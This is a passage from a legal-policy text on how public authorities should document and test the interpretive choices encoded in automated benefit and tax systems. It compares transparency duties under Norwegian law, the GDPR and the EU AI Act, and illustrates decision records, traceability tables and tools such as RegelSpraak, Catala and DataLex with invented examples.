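The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, imposes much more detailed documentation duties, but it is unclear whether they apply to rule-based systems. The Act defines an AI system partly by its ability to infer from its input how to generate outputs such as decisions. Its preamble excludes systems that use rules defined solely by people to automatically carry out operations, but the same passage includes "logic- and knowledge-based approaches" that infer from encoded knowledge.

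Anna's system fits both descriptions. People wrote all three of its rules, which points towards the exclusion, but an inference engine chains those rules to derive a conclusion that nobody entered. Under the European Commission's guidelines of February 2025, which do not bind the courts, expert systems with inference engines are an example of AI, while programs that only follow predefined instructions fall outside the definition. A tax calculator that performs fixed steps is probably not an AI system. An authority that uses a general inference engine with a large body of rules should be prepared for its system to count as AI.

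If the AI Act covered systems that separate the rules from the engine but not systems with the same rules written into procedural code, an authority could avoid the Act's duties by choosing the design that is harder to check.

A system that does count as AI is in principle high-risk if a public authority uses it to decide whether people are eligible for essential benefits, or to reduce or reclaim those benefits. Some systems with only a minor or preparatory role are not classed as high-risk. The provider of a high-risk system must prepare technical documentation that includes the main design choices, with the reasons and assumptions behind them. This comes close to requiring a record of interpretive choices, but the documentation is meant for supervisory authorities, not appellants. The person affected has a separate right to an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the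 decision. This right covers decisions taken "on the basis of" the system's output, so it also applies when the system only supports the decision.

These duties were due to apply from August 2026. As Cornelißen notes, an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems of this kind. An authority now planning a new benefits system will probably still be running it then, so designing the documentation for the present rules alone would be unwise.

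### Security, gaming and trade secrets

All these laws allow some secrecy. Under section 13, the "special considerations" that can prevent publication include security and, according to the ministry, the risk that publication would defeat the system's purpose, for example because people could adapt to a control system if they knew its details. Some methods may also be a supplier's trade secrets. Sivilombudet agrees that authorities should not publish such information, but adds that secrecy must not prevent people from understanding how the authority has resolved the legal questions.

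The security argument applies mainly to technical details. Knowing how an authority's servers communicate may help someone attack them, but knowing how the authority interprets "lives alone" would not. Source code is a harder case because it may contain both kinds of information. French law therefore allows an authority to withhold code if disclosure would endanger its information systems, but the authority can still publish the rules in another form.

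A more serious concern is that people will game published rules. Suppose a tax authority accepts deductions automatically up to 5,000 euros and sends larger claims to an official. If it publishes the limit, some people will claim 4,990 euros to avoid review. The authority can keep the limit secret without hiding any law, because the limit only determines whom it checks and doesn't affect what anyone is entitled to. This reasoning doesn't extend to conditions for receiving a benefit, because people can't show that they meet a condition they don't know about.

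Publishing a condition can invite cheating. Once Anna's neighbours know that the system checks only the register, one of them might ask a partner not to register at the address. This would work because the register is an imperfect test of living alone. Keeping the condition secret would make that weakness harder to exploit, but also harder to criticise, which would harm honest applicants with lodgers. The authority would do better to publish the condition and keep secret how it selects cases for inspection.

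A supplier may have good reason to protect the inference engine it sells to other customers as a trade secret. It has a much weaker claim to the authority's interpretation of a statute, since the authority is responsible for that interpretation and applies it to the public. An authority can avoid most of the conflict over trade secrets by reserving the right in the contract to publish the encoded rules and the reasons for them.

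The Court of Justice dealt with the remaining conflicts in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, ruling that an organisation that relies on a trade secret must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see. National law may not exclude access as a general rule whenever it would reveal a trade secret, as an Austrian provision had done. An independent body can therefore test the claim of secrecy, but only after somebody has brought a dispute. Section 13 itself provides no comparable procedure for an authority that decides not to publish.

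Advokatforeningen therefore wants the regulation to define the exception clearly and authorities to interpret it narrowly. It also wants the regulation to state that the exception removes only the duty to publish. A party could still see the documentation through the right of access to their own case, and others could request it under the freedom of information act. The press organisations Norsk Journalistlag, Norsk Redaktørforening and Norsk Presseforbund argue in their *Innspill* (2025) that automation must not weaken authorities' duty to keep records or the public's right of access to them. Documenting the legal content separately from the technical and control details from the start would make disclosure easier, because an authority that mixes them in one document will be tempted to withhold all of it.

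### The main duties compared

| Duty | Systems covered | Who may see what | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norway, section 13 | Automated case processing systems, apparently including decision support | Everyone: documentation of the legal content, unless special considerations weigh against it | Passed in 2025, expected to take effect in 2027; regulation in preparation |
| Norway, section 12 | Decisions under Article 22 of the GDPR, including automated parts that serve as central decision support | The person affected: an explanation, with a right to manual review | As for section 13 |
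| EU, Article 15 of the GDPR | Solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects | The person affected, on request: the procedure and principles applied to their data | In force; interpreted in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* in 2025 |
| UK, Article 22C of the UK GDPR | Significant decisions without meaningful human involvement | The person affected: information about the decision | In force since February 2026 |
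| France, rules on algorithmic decisions | Individual decisions based on algorithmic processing, including decision support | The person affected: a notice and, on request, the rules as applied. Everyone: the main rules online and source code on request, with exceptions | In force |
| Austria, section 18a | Fully automated written decisions | Everyone: the types of case and general data protection information. The recipient: a notice that the decision was automated | Approved by both houses in autumn 2026; takes effect after promulgation |
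| Australia, Privacy Act | Programs that make significant decisions using personal information, or contribute substantially and directly to them | Everyone: the kinds of decisions and personal information, in a privacy policy | Applies from 10 December 2026 |
| EU, AI Act | High-risk AI systems; the position of rule-based systems is partly unsettled | Supervisory authorities: technical documentation. The person affected: the system's role and the main elements of the decision | High-risk duties for benefit systems apply from 2 December 2027 |

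## Writing the decision record

A decision record is a written entry that sets out the alternatives, reasons and sources for one interpretive choice, and who approved it. *Fra lovtekst til programkode* (Schartum 2012), a Norwegian guide to turning statutes into program code, describes a choice that needed such a record. At the time, Norway based unemployment benefit on a person's earnings in the last calendar year or their average earnings over the last three years, whichever was higher. The statute did not cover someone who had income figures for only two years and had earned more in the earlier one. An official could ignore the earlier year, average the two years, or divide their total by three, counting the missing year as zero income. An early version of the calculation program always divided by three.

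Suppose a claimant under those rules earned 420,000 kroner in the first year and 300,000 in the second. Averaging the two years gives her a basis of 360,000 kroner. Dividing their total by three gives only 240,000, so her basis is instead the 300,000 she earned in the second year. Schartum did not think the programmed answer was obviously right, and in 2012 he had not checked whether the system still used it. A claimant could have found out which method the system used only by asking, and she would first have had to know that the rules could be read in more than one way.

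### The fields and who needs them

A record should start by citing the exact sentence of the provision it interprets, because when parliament amends that sentence, the people who maintain the system have to find every choice that depended on the old wording. It should then state the question in words that someone without technical training can follow. For example, "If a person has income figures for only two of the last three years, do we divide by two or by three?" lets an appellant see at once whether her case depends on the answer, while "How do we calculate income?" is too broad for that.

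An appellant's lawyer needs to see the readings the team considered, ideally with the result each gives for the same example person. The record has to state the reading the authority chose as exactly as the program does, since a court will compare it with the statute. Even small gaps matter, such as those Schartum mentions in statutes that prescribe one calculation above a certain amount and another below it, but don't cover the amount itself.

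The reasons should include the arguments against the chosen reading, with a source for each. They should also distinguish legal arguments from reasons of convenience, because a judge will want to know which kind decided the matter. For example, "The register has no figures for the third year" may explain why a team divided by three, but it is not evidence of what the statute means.

People affected by a decision, and the caseworkers who answer their calls, need to know which data stand for a legal concept and what those data leave out. In a hypothetical example, Schartum uses register data to define "cohabitants" as two unmarried adults who have shared an address for three years and support children together. A childless couple cannot meet this definition, however long they have lived together. The record should mention this exclusion, because the register entries in a single case don't show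 it.

The record should have a separate field for the groups who lose by the choice. Whoever approves the choice should know whom it will hurt, and an appeal body can use the same information to judge whether a complaint is likely to concern one person or thousands. The team should describe people by their situation ("people whose earnings fell in their second year at work") and estimate their number and the largest loss. This field also helps to show whether the authority has the power to make the choice. Schartum argues that the authority needs a change in the law if an encoded definition of cohabitants excludes people who used to count.

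The record should identify the person who actually approved the reading, if only by job title, and who advised them. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Automated decision making* (2025), guidance from the office that drafts Australia's federal bills, requires a provision that authorises automated decisions to nominate a person, by position or title, with ultimate responsibility for them. That person will usually be a minister or the head of an agency, who may never have heard of the interpretive question. Juristforbundet's *Forskrift om automatisert saksbehandling i forvaltningen* (2025), a submission from Norway's largest union of lawyers, provides a further reason to identify the approver. Nav's directorate designs the benefit agency's automated decisions, and a unit of the same directorate hears the appeals. An appellant there has good reason to ask whether the reviewers belong to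 the body that approved the reading.

The dates of validity matter most to a court, which has to apply the right version. It must be clear whether a date refers to the day of the decision or to the period the benefit covers, because someone may claim February's benefit in April. The last field lists the events that should trigger a review, and the latest date for a review if none of them occurs. For the cohabitant definition, one trigger is a judgment that two years at the same address are enough, or that a shared address is not enough if the couple don't actually live together.

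### What official guidance asks for

The two Norwegian submissions of October 2025, from the parliamentary ombudsman and the Bar Association, cover much of this. So do the lawyers' union and *Automated Decision Making* (2025), the Commonwealth Ombudsman's guide for Australian federal agencies. The guide dates from 2007, and the information commissioner and the Attorney-General's Department were also involved in the latest version. A dash in the table means that the document does not expressly ask for the item.

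| Field | Sivilombudet | Bar Association | Juristforbundet | Commonwealth Ombudsman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provision and other sources | – | Sources applied | Sources and their weight | A citation for every rule |
| Question, chosen reading, reasons | How the authority settled doubts and handled discretion | How it interpreted the sources | Interpretations, and limits on discretion | Choices about discretion |
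| Rejected readings | – | – | – | – |
| Data | Data used and where they come from | Types of fact | Types and sources of data, handling of errors | Agreed definitions of terms such as "income" |
| Groups who lose | – | – | – | – |
| Approval | Whether a power to make regulations supports the reading | – | – | Verification by the unit responsible for the policy |
| Dates and review | Documentation kept up to date | How the authority takes account of changes in the law | Periodic audits with yearly public reports | Old versions of rules for backdated decisions, and a history of changes |

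The ombudsman suggested most of its items as topics the ministry might consider, but it was firm that the regulation should set minimum contents. The Bar Association supplied the best test for any list, which is whether outsiders can check how the law was applied in a decision. A list of sources and the chosen reading will often be enough for a specialist to do this. Most appellants would also need to know which readings were rejected and which groups lose out.

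Under the voluntary Australian checklist, agencies should ask whether they have "adequately recorded" their choices about discretion but, oddly, only whether they have "appropriately resolved" ambiguities in the law. The guide also recommends that rules closely follow the structure of the legislation, partly to avoid unnecessary interpretation. This makes rules easier to compare with their source, but it does not settle what "monthly income" means, because even a rule that copies the legislation word for word can still need a number.

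Sivilombudet's guide *Digital forvaltning* is similarly weak on documentation. It requires authorities to base interpretive choices on legal sources and involve lawyers, but states only that they "should" document those choices. This recommendation is one short sentence and appears in neither the guide's checklist nor its list of possible errors, so a project manager who worked only from the checklist would not learn of it.

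In the submission, the ombudsman also asks for plain language and for publication by the time the system starts. Schartum also wants ordinary prose for doubtful questions, written much like the circulars officials already know. A decision record should be written in the same style.

Australian law gives agencies an incentive to publish their decision rules on time. Agencies must publish their operational information, which includes the rules they apply in making decisions, according to OAIC's *Automated decision making and public reporting under the Freedom of Information Act*, a report from the information commissioner. A person must not suffer any prejudice from an unpublished rule if they could lawfully have avoided that prejudice had they known the rule. Dina, the claimant in the supplement example, might have asked her employer to pay her holiday money after June if she had known that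 a high income in May would count against April. The report followed a check of 23 agencies' websites in October 2025. The commissioner found good practice but room for improvement, and promised in OAIC's *Australian Information Commissioner highlights improved transparency and integrity for government agencies* to start consulting on new guidelines in 2026.

### A complete record

The supplement statute grants 20 per cent of the amount by which monthly income falls below 1,500 euros. Suppose the authority decides to average income over the months in a claim. Its record might look like this, with every source and figure invented:

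| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Provision | Supplement Act, section 4, first sentence, as in force on 1 January 2026 |
| Question | If a claim covers several months, is "monthly income" the income of each month or the average over the claim? |
| Readings considered | A: each month separately. B: the average over the months claimed. For incomes of 900, 2,100 and 1,200 euros, A pays 180 euros in total and B pays 60. |
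| Reading chosen | B. The system adds up the income for the months claimed, divides by their number, and pays 20 per cent of any shortfall for each month. |
| Reasons and sources | For B: the bill (page 14) describes the supplement as help for people whose income is "low over time"; section 6 has people claim for three months at once. For A: the words "monthly income"; section 7 makes claimants report changes every month. No court or appeal body has decided the point. The legal department considers both readings defensible and A closer to the wording. |
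| Data | Gross pay in the payroll register, by month of payment. The register does not show when the person did the work. Holiday pay counts as income (separate record). |
| Who loses | People with income above 1,500 euros in one month and below it in another: seasonal workers, people with irregular shifts, people who receive a lump sum. Of 10,000 closed claims from 2025, 1,200 would have received less under B than under A, by 70 euros on average. Some would have received nothing. Nobody would have received more. |
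| Approved by | Director-General, 12 January 2026, as a published policy, on the advice of the head of the legal department |
| Valid | For benefit months from 1 March 2026. Published on 16 February 2026. |
| Review | If a court or appeal body interprets "monthly income"; if parliament amends section 4, 6 or 7; if more than 20 appeals in a quarter raise the point; otherwise by 1 March 2028 |

Dina claimed for April to June 2026 and received 60 euros. Her income matches the example in this record, so she knows that the other reading would have given her 120 euros more. Her lawyer can start from the authority's arguments for reading A and add that a page in a bill is a weak reason to depart from the words of the Act. The lawyer can also ask whether the Director-General had the power to choose the less natural reading. The appeal body can see that her case depends on a question of law, that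 about one claim in eight raises the same question, and that no earlier ruling binds it.

The record does not prove that reading A is right or that the payroll register has Dina's correct pay. Nor does it prove that the program calculates as described, which would require a link between the record and the code. It also cannot rule out that the Director-General's real motive was to save money and that somebody found page 14 afterwards.

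An authority may be reluctant to document its interpretive choices because doing so could give its opponents arguments. Schartum believes that plain legal errors are rare in such systems and that documentation is more useful for letting people challenge debatable readings. The wrongly encoded rules in Colorado's benefits system suggest that he was too optimistic about errors. He is right, though, that a specific objection carries more weight than a general complaint and gives the appeal body something definite to decide. Documentation also saves the authority work, because its staff do not have to reconstruct the reasoning for each appeal.

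### A poor record of the same choice

The same authority could have written this instead:

> Income calculation. The system calculates income under section 4 as an average over the claim period, to ensure equal treatment and efficient processing. Source: payroll register. Clarified with the legal department. Last updated 3 September 2026.

Every sentence may be true, and the language is plain enough. Dina would learn that the system averages, which is somewhat useful. She could appeal, since appellants don't have to identify the exact mistake, and she could request the correspondence with the legal department.

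But Dina would have to discover reading A herself, find the arguments for it and work out what it would have paid her. "In accordance with section 4" suggests that the statute requires averaging, and a busy appeal body might assume it does. Equal treatment doesn't favor either reading, since a program that calculates month by month also treats everyone alike. "Clarified" could mean that the lawyers approved the reading, or that they objected and somebody overruled them. Because the authority overwrote the entry in September, she can't establish whether it averaged income when it decided her claim.

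### How records fail

An authority may write its reasons long after the choice, typically when an appeal arrives or an auditor announces a visit. The dates often reveal this. The record may be dated after the release it concerns, or its reasons may rest on a judgment that came later. A lack of counter-arguments is another sign, because people who really had to choose usually remember the arguments against their choice. Later reasons can still be good, and an authority should be free to add them as long as it dates them and leaves the original entry in place. The Commonwealth Ombudsman recommends a modification history that shows who created a document, who changed it, when, and what they changed. With such a history, a court can distinguish the reasons the authority had at the time from those it found later.

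A team can also produce hundreds of records about trivial matters, such as the format of a date field, while the difficult choices go unrecorded. This can happen without bad faith, because trivial records are quick to write and nobody disputes them. A manager who counts records will make the problem worse. If the field for groups who lose is empty in 190 of 200 records, the team has either encoded an unusually clear statute or documented the wrong things.

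Choices that nobody noticed are harder to deal with. Schartum points out that developers can't document a legal question they have overlooked, so a complete set of records doesn't prove that the team found every choice. A missed choice may show up when officials keep correcting the same kind of case by hand, or when appeals repeatedly succeed for the same reason. The Australian guide suggests letting outsiders both verify rules that rest on contested interpretations and supply scenarios that test the system's limits. A tenants' adviser, for example, would probably think of the lodger with his own kitchen sooner than a programmer would.

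An authority can even estimate how many questions it has missed, by the method ecologists use to count animals they can't all catch. Two lawyers read the same provisions separately and list every question they find. Suppose the first finds 20, the second finds 15, and 10 are on both lists. The second lawyer found half of the first lawyer's questions, so her 15 are probably about half of all there are:

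20 × 15 ÷ 10 = 30

Together the lists contain 25 different questions, which leaves about five that neither lawyer saw. The estimate assumes that the lawyers work independently and that all questions are equally easy to spot. Lawyers with the same training tend to miss the same things, so the number that both missed is probably higher.

Records also go out of date, either because the system changes and nobody corrects the text, or because the law changes and the system stays the same. Schartum describes a specification that names one register as the source of a fact, until technical problems force the developers to use another. He proposes that the developers check every point of the specification against the finished system and correct the specification where they differ. When the law changes, Sivilombudet warns, a decision may require facts that nobody expected to need. The easiest sign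 to check is an overdue review date, which the authority can detect automatically. The authority should keep expired records, because an appeal may concern a decision from years ago.

### Which choices deserve a record

The obvious objection to documenting every interpretive choice is the time it takes. A large benefits system contains thousands of small decisions, and lawyers who fill in ten fields for each would have little time for other work. One could also object that nobody required this of officials who decided cases by hand. Schartum accepts that documentation creates more openness than manual casework ever offered, but he thinks this is justified because the developers have already made a general decision that covers future cases. An official who interprets the statute afresh in each case has no such decision to disclose.

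He also suggests limiting the work by using the specification, which the team has to write anyway, as the basic documentation. This takes little extra work once the developers have confirmed that the system matches it. In his view, fuller documentation is needed only where the team resolved a doubt about interpretation, decided how to handle discretion or added a rule that is not in the sources.

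"Doubtful" is a risky test on its own, because it depends on whether somebody felt a doubt. Outcomes are a better guide. A choice deserves a full record if at least one of the following is true:

- A realistic applicant would get a different result, or lose the chance to appeal, under another defensible reading.
- The system settles something that the statute leaves to an official's judgement.
- A register or form field stands for a legal concept, and the two can differ for real people.

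Everything else can stay as a line in the specification. If the difference is a few euros and nobody loses the benefit altogether, as with most rounding, a short record is enough. It should include the provision, the question, the chosen reading, a reason, the approver and the dates. The team still has to multiply that difference by the number of recipients before treating it as small.

If 60 choices in a system pass this test and each record takes three hours, documenting them takes 180 hours, or just under five weeks of one person's time. If a court later rejects the averaging rule and the authority handles 100,000 claims a year, it will have to correct about 12,000 claims for every year the rule was in use, which takes 4,000 hours at 20 minutes each. With a record, the first appellant could have raised the mistake in the first months, and the authority would already know which claims to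 reopen, though the record might not have prevented the mistake. The benefit is smaller for a scheme with a few hundred recipients, where sending the doubtful cases to an official may be less work than encoding and documenting a rule for them.

When a system has been running for years, the people who made the choices may have left, and the authority can rarely write all the records at once. It can start with the provisions that produce the most successful appeals. If it has to infer the reasons for a choice from old code and emails, it should mark the record as a reconstruction and leave the approver field empty if nobody knows who approved the choice.

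## Tying the record to the rules and testing both

According to Dina's record, the system averages income over the claim. To check that the program does this, an appeal body needs to be able to trace the words of the statute to the rule that encodes them, and the rule back to those words.

A list of links is enough. Suppose section 3 of Anna's statute grants the housing allowance to a person who "lives alone on a low income", and section 9 withholds it from anyone who owns a holiday home. The authority could keep this list:

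| Provision | Decision record | Rule | Data definition | Tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Section 3 as a whole | None needed | Entitlement rule | – | T1–T4 |
| Section 3, "lives alone" | R14 | Household rule | Other adults at the address, population register | T5–T12 |
| Section 3, "low income" | R15 | Income rule | Income in the latest tax assessment | T13–T18 |
| Section 9 | R16 | Holiday-home rule | Homes owned, land register | T19–T22 |

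Anna's lawyer can start from "lives alone" and find the household rule and the reasons for it. A developer about to change that rule can start from the rule and see which record will need correcting and which tests to repeat.

A program can also search the list for provisions without a rule, which the team may have forgotten or left to officials, and for rules without a provision, where the team may have added a condition that is not in the law. The limits that wrongly kept cancer patients in Colorado from getting medical cover would have had no provision in the first column, unless somebody had entered the wrong section.

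### One provision, one rule

Isomorphism is a design in which each encoded rule corresponds to an identifiable provision of the law. An isomorphic encoding of sections 3 and 9 has a rule and a separate exception:

- Rule 3: a person is entitled to the allowance if the person lives alone and has a low income.
- Rule 9: rule 3 does not apply to a person who owns a holiday home.

A developer could instead write a single rule requiring that the applicant lives alone, has a low income and does not own a holiday home. That is shorter, but it mixes two sections. Suppose section 9 also covers a moving grant and a heating supplement, and the developer has copied the holiday-home condition into all three rules. If parliament repeals section 9, somebody has to find and delete all three copies, whereas in the isomorphic version they only have to delete rule 9. If they miss the copy in the heating supplement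 rule, the system will go on refusing heating supplements under the repealed section.

*Legal interpretation in expert systems* (Poulin, Bratley and colleagues, 1993) discusses four benefits that Bench-Capon and Coenen claimed for isomorphic design: developers can divide a complex text into manageable pieces, check the rules systematically, see what to change when the law changes, and follow the system's reasoning more easily. Poulin and colleagues found the arguments about checking and maintenance the most convincing, but called the advantage "purely theoretical" so far because nobody had built a useful system with a purely isomorphic design.

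One difficulty is that a rule may draw on several sources. The Dutch tax administration has a rule on who must file an income tax return, and Staten-Generaal's *Voorbeeld van een Regelspraak-regel*, an annex for the Dutch parliament, traces it to three texts. A statute lets the tax inspector "invite" anyone who is probably liable to tax to file a return, which in practice obliges them to file. A published decree lists groups the inspector will always invite, such as registered entrepreneurs. An internal policy document adds foreign taxpayers who owned property in the Netherlands, such as a holiday home, the year before.

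If the administration linked this rule only to the statute, the link would be correct but of little use, because a German with a holiday home in Zeeland would find a section that does not mention property. The administration would have to link each condition to its own source, and even then she couldn't read the internal document unless the administration published it. The rule is also more precise than its sources about whether a person must meet all the conditions or just one. The team added that precision and may need to record that it did.

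### Running rival readings

Isomorphism also becomes awkward when a provision has more than one defensible reading. Poulin and colleagues propose keeping the link to the provision but writing a separate rule for each reading. Labels on each rule identify the provision and the method of interpretation that supports the reading. A second layer of rules, called "metarules", then selects which of these rules the inference engine may use. The metarules never let a rule and its opposite into the same argument, so each line of reasoning is coherent even though the knowledge base contains contradictions.

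For the supplement statute, the knowledge base would contain two rules on the period (month by month, or the average) and two on holiday pay (it counts, or it doesn't). Dina would receive 60 euros under a metarule that selects the readings the authority has approved, and 240 under one that selects the readings most favourable to the claimant. Poulin and colleagues use a similar example, in which officials who want to be careful with public money and a claimants' association that wants to maximise payments argue from the same statute.

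Metarules can also set an order of preference. Poulin and colleagues borrow one from a study of nine countries led by the legal scholars Neil MacCormick and Robert Summers. It starts with the language of the provision, turns to its legal context if there is reason to, and then to its purpose. The system should still give a single answer in clear cases.

An authority could use this design to find out which interpretive choices matter to a given person. It can't try every combination, since 60 choices with two readings each allow more than a billion billion. Changing one reading at a time takes only 60 extra runs but can miss a choice that matters only in combination with another. Suppose the system calculates month by month and leaves out holiday pay, so that Dina gets 240 euros. Switching only to the average changes nothing, so the choice of period looks irrelevant to her. Switching to the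 average and also counting holiday pay reduces her supplement to 60 euros. Testing every pair of changes as well would take another 1,770 runs, which is manageable for a computer.

Poulin and colleagues described a design but did not test a working system. Merigoux (2022), in *The Specification Problem of Legal Expert Systems*, adds that encoding more and more interpretations is costly and that developers often can't foresee them all. A live system must also decide each claim under one reading, so whoever chooses the metarule that selects it is making an interpretive choice that needs approval and a record. Rival readings are therefore more useful in a test environment, where lawyers can see the consequences of a choice before they approve it.

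### Annotating the law first: RegelSpraak and ALEF

Staff at the Dutch tax administration write rules in RegelSpraak, the restricted form of Dutch, but they analyse the law first. Ausems, Bulles and Lokin (2021), in *Law Analysis for a practicable execution of legislation with IT systems*, set out six steps:

1. The team chooses the texts to analyse by asking a main question, such as who is entitled to a housing allowance.
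2. It marks the legal structure of the text. In Anna's statute, "a person" is a legal subject and "lives alone" is a condition.
3. It defines each term and writes concrete examples, such as a tenant with a lodger.
4. Lawyers, analysts and developers test the definitions on these examples and on longer scenarios.
5. If the team has had to add something that no law or policy contains, it reports the gap to the unit responsible for policy.
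6. It turns the results into a formal model.

The fifth step would matter most to Anna. Her statute doesn't mention the population register, so the team would have to report the household rule as missing policy instead of quietly encoding it.

For the second step, *Wetsanalyse met het juridisch analyseschema 1.0.10* (Ausems, Bulles and Lokin, 2024) suggests questions that help the team classify each phrase, such as "Who has the right?" to find the legal subject. The scheme also separates variables, which differ from person to person, from parameters, which are the same for everyone during a given period. Anna's income is a variable, and the limit of 20,000 euros is the value of a parameter.

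Rule analysts then write the rules, using fixed sentence patterns in which the result comes first and the conditions follow. In English, two of Anna's rules might read:

> An applicant is entitled to the allowance if he satisfies all of the following conditions:
> – he is living alone
> – his assessed income is less than the INCOME LIMIT.
>
> An applicant is living alone if the number of other adults registered at his address is equal to 0.

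The rules and their test cases go into ALEF (Agile Law Execution Factory), the administration's software for developing such systems. *RegelSpraak* (Corsius, Hoppenbrouwers and colleagues, 2021) describes how a tax expert then checks whether the rules give the right outcomes in the test cases, the software translates the rules into code for a commercial rule engine, and the team reruns the tests before putting the result into use.

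A lawyer can read these sentences, though the first doesn't show how the system tests whether someone lives alone. ALEF's training material, regels.overheid.nl's *Regels en gegevens*, recommends such labels because they save developers from repeating conditions in every rule. Its example is a "taxed journey", which stands for a destination reachable by train and more than zero kilometres away. The labels make the rules easier to read, but an appellant has to look up each one to find the interpretive choice behind it.

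Linking the rules back to the law also takes effort. *Are tax specialists the new programmers* (2020), a set of slides on the process, provides for links from the rules to the annotated legal text only "where possible". Zuurmond and colleagues, who built an explanation method on ALEF, note that the modeller can enter the source of a rule.

Older rules are harder to link. Corsius and colleagues report that when the administration first adopted RegelSpraak, it converted more than 2,300 existing rules from spreadsheets. The conversion made the rules readable but did not show that they matched the law. The team wrote rules directly from the legislation only in a later trial, on the Health Insurance Act.

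Belastingdienst's *Leidraad voor Wetsanalyse op maat* (2023), the tax administration's own guide, covers old systems that contain undocumented choices. If the administration wants to replace such a system without changing its results, the team should at least find those choices, have them recorded as policy and link the rules to their legal sources. The guide generally advises against building a new model purely from the law in this situation, because the results might differ from the old ones and no longer match the software that outside suppliers have built. However, this approach can keep a wrong reading of the law in use, now documented and linked to a source. Before approving such a record, a lawyer should ask whether the administration would choose the same reading today.

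The method is now spreading from tax officials to the people who draft laws. KCBR's *(ICT-)Uitvoeringsgericht wetgeven* (2026), guidance for Dutch policy staff and legislative lawyers, describes such analysis as always necessary when IT systems will carry out a law, although teams may skip some steps. Under the guidance, team members should identify and discuss where they interpret the draft differently. However, Mariette Lokin, one of the method's authors, said in an interview for DEI Jaarboek's *Van wet tot digitaal loket* that developers still have to settle interpretations themselves because they have little or no contact with the people who make the laws. For example, they might interpret "predominantly" as 70 per cent because a computer can work with that figure.

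### Statute and code in one file: Catala

Catala grew out of what Merigoux calls the specification problem. The specification, the text that describes what a program should do, is in this case the law. But law is written in ordinary language to settle political compromises, and a program has to be exact. Merigoux distinguishes laws that prescribe the steps to a result, such as a tax calculation, from laws that only restrict the result, such as a ban on discrimination in university admissions. Programmers can translate the first kind into code far more directly.

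Even a law that prescribes every step can be ambiguous. Legislators can fix ambiguous grammar or conflicting articles by making the text more precise, but Merigoux considers it a more serious problem when they have deliberately left a concept open. A person can argue for her own interpretation of such a concept in court, but when a program applies the law, she is like a defendant who may use only the prosecutor's interpretations.

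Catala's developers respond by having a lawyer and a programmer work together on one small piece of text at a time. They place the provision in the file and the code directly below it. Sections 3 and 9 of Anna's statute might look like this, in simplified form:

```
Section 3. A person who lives alone on a low income
is entitled to a housing allowance.

  scope Allowance:
    label section_3
    rule entitled under condition
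      lives_alone and low_income
    consequence fulfilled

Section 9. Section 3 does not apply to a person
who owns a holiday home.

  scope Allowance:
    exception section_3
    rule entitled under condition
      owns_holiday_home
    consequence not fulfilled
```

The programmer proposes a rough translation of the law into code, and the lawyer looks for a situation that breaks it. In Merigoux's example, a programmer working on social benefits assumes that every child belongs to one household, and the lawyer asks about parents who share custody. They then look for a provision on shared custody, revise the code and try again. The two have to work together, but neither has to learn the other's profession.

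When parliament amends section 9, the people who maintain the file can see which code to reconsider. The layout does not show why the team chose one reading over another, so the file needs a third element, a link to the decision record. A reader of the code above would also have to find out where `lives_alone` gets its value.

France's finance administration uses Catala for tax law, a demanding field with many exceptions to exceptions. Catala has an advantage there because it lets each exception stay beside its own article.

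### Keeping the statute's words: DataLex

Developers who use DataLex stay even closer to the statute. They first divide a section into its paragraphs and then into single statements that can be true or false. Mowbray and colleagues illustrate this with section 114 of Australia's Patents Act, which applies only if three paragraphs all apply. The first of these depends on the statement that "a complete specification has been amended". The developer writes the rules in yscript, a language that resembles English. Section 3 of Anna's statute might become:

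```
RULE Housing Allowance Act section 3 PROVIDES
  section 3 applies ONLY IF
    the person lives alone AND
    the person has a low income
```

DataLex can generate a question about whether the person lives alone, an explanation of why it matters, and a final report using only this rule. Nobody has to write those texts separately, so they can't become inconsistent with the rule. The software also adds links to the legislation and case law on AustLII's website.

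The rule matches the statute so well partly because it leaves the difficult term uninterpreted. Mowbray and colleagues treat interpreting such terms as outside the scope of the encoded legislation. That suits an adviser who can read the case law and answer the question about living alone. But an authority that wants to decide 50,000 claims without asking anyone still needs something like the household rule. It should keep that rule in a separate layer with its own record, so nobody mistakes it for part of the statute.

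AustLII recommended much the same separation to the royal commission on Robodebt. In *Applying the Rule of Law in Automated Decision Systems*, Mowbray, Chung and Greenleaf (2023) propose that federal systems be required to represent the law separately from the rest of the program, with a separate rule for each section of legislation where possible. They believe their recommendations would prevent similar errors. A developer looking for a section to attach to income averaging would have had trouble finding one, but preventing the error would also have required someone with authority to stop the project.

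AustLII has also developed a way of drafting laws so that DataLex can run them almost directly. Drafters put one statement in each paragraph and join the paragraphs with fixed connectors such as "and:" and "or:". The result is both law and code, though Mowbray and colleagues acknowledge that its terms raise the same questions of interpretation. The applications that AustLII listed in 2023, on subjects such as modern slavery and hairdressing, were examples that anyone could run on its website. They are weaker evidence than the Dutch tax systems of how well the approach works in mass administration.

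### Tests that lawyers have agreed

A test case consists of the facts of a real or invented case and the result the program should give. Programmers and lawyers can both understand it. Merigoux compares a test case to a court judgment written in advance. He found that test cases were the main way of checking legal programs in the parts of the French administration he observed.

A test case documents an interpretation only if a lawyer has worked out the expected result from the law. If a developer runs the program and copies its answer into the test, the test will pass even if the program misapplies the law. Two lawyers could calculate the expected results separately before anyone runs the program. If they disagree and neither has made an arithmetic mistake, they have probably found an interpretive question.

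The tests should include boundary cases, where a small change in the facts could change the outcome. These five cases belong to the record on averaging, and none of them includes holiday pay:

| Income over three months (euros) | Expected result: average, as approved (euros) | Result under the rejected month-by-month reading (euros) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000; 1,000; 1,000 | 300 | 300 |
| 1,500; 1,500; 1,500 | 0 | 0 |
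| 900; 2,100; 1,200 | 60 | 180 |
| 900; 2,400; 1,200 | 0 | 180 |
| 1,499; 1,501; 1,500 | 0 | 0.20 |

If a programmer accidentally replaced the average with a month-by-month calculation, the first two tests would still pass, but the other three would fail. Every decision record should therefore have at least one test that would give a different result under each rejected reading. The table also shows readers what difference the choice makes in money, which may be clearer than the record's description of the rule.

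No authority can test every combination of facts. Merigoux mentions that France's income tax program has several thousand input variables, and that testers would need a case for every combination that triggers a particular provision. Even 20 yes-or-no facts can combine in 1,048,576 ways, and a lawyer who spent five minutes on each would need about 50 working years. Merigoux therefore recommends that lawyers and programmers also review the code together, because a reader may notice an assumption that no test case covers.

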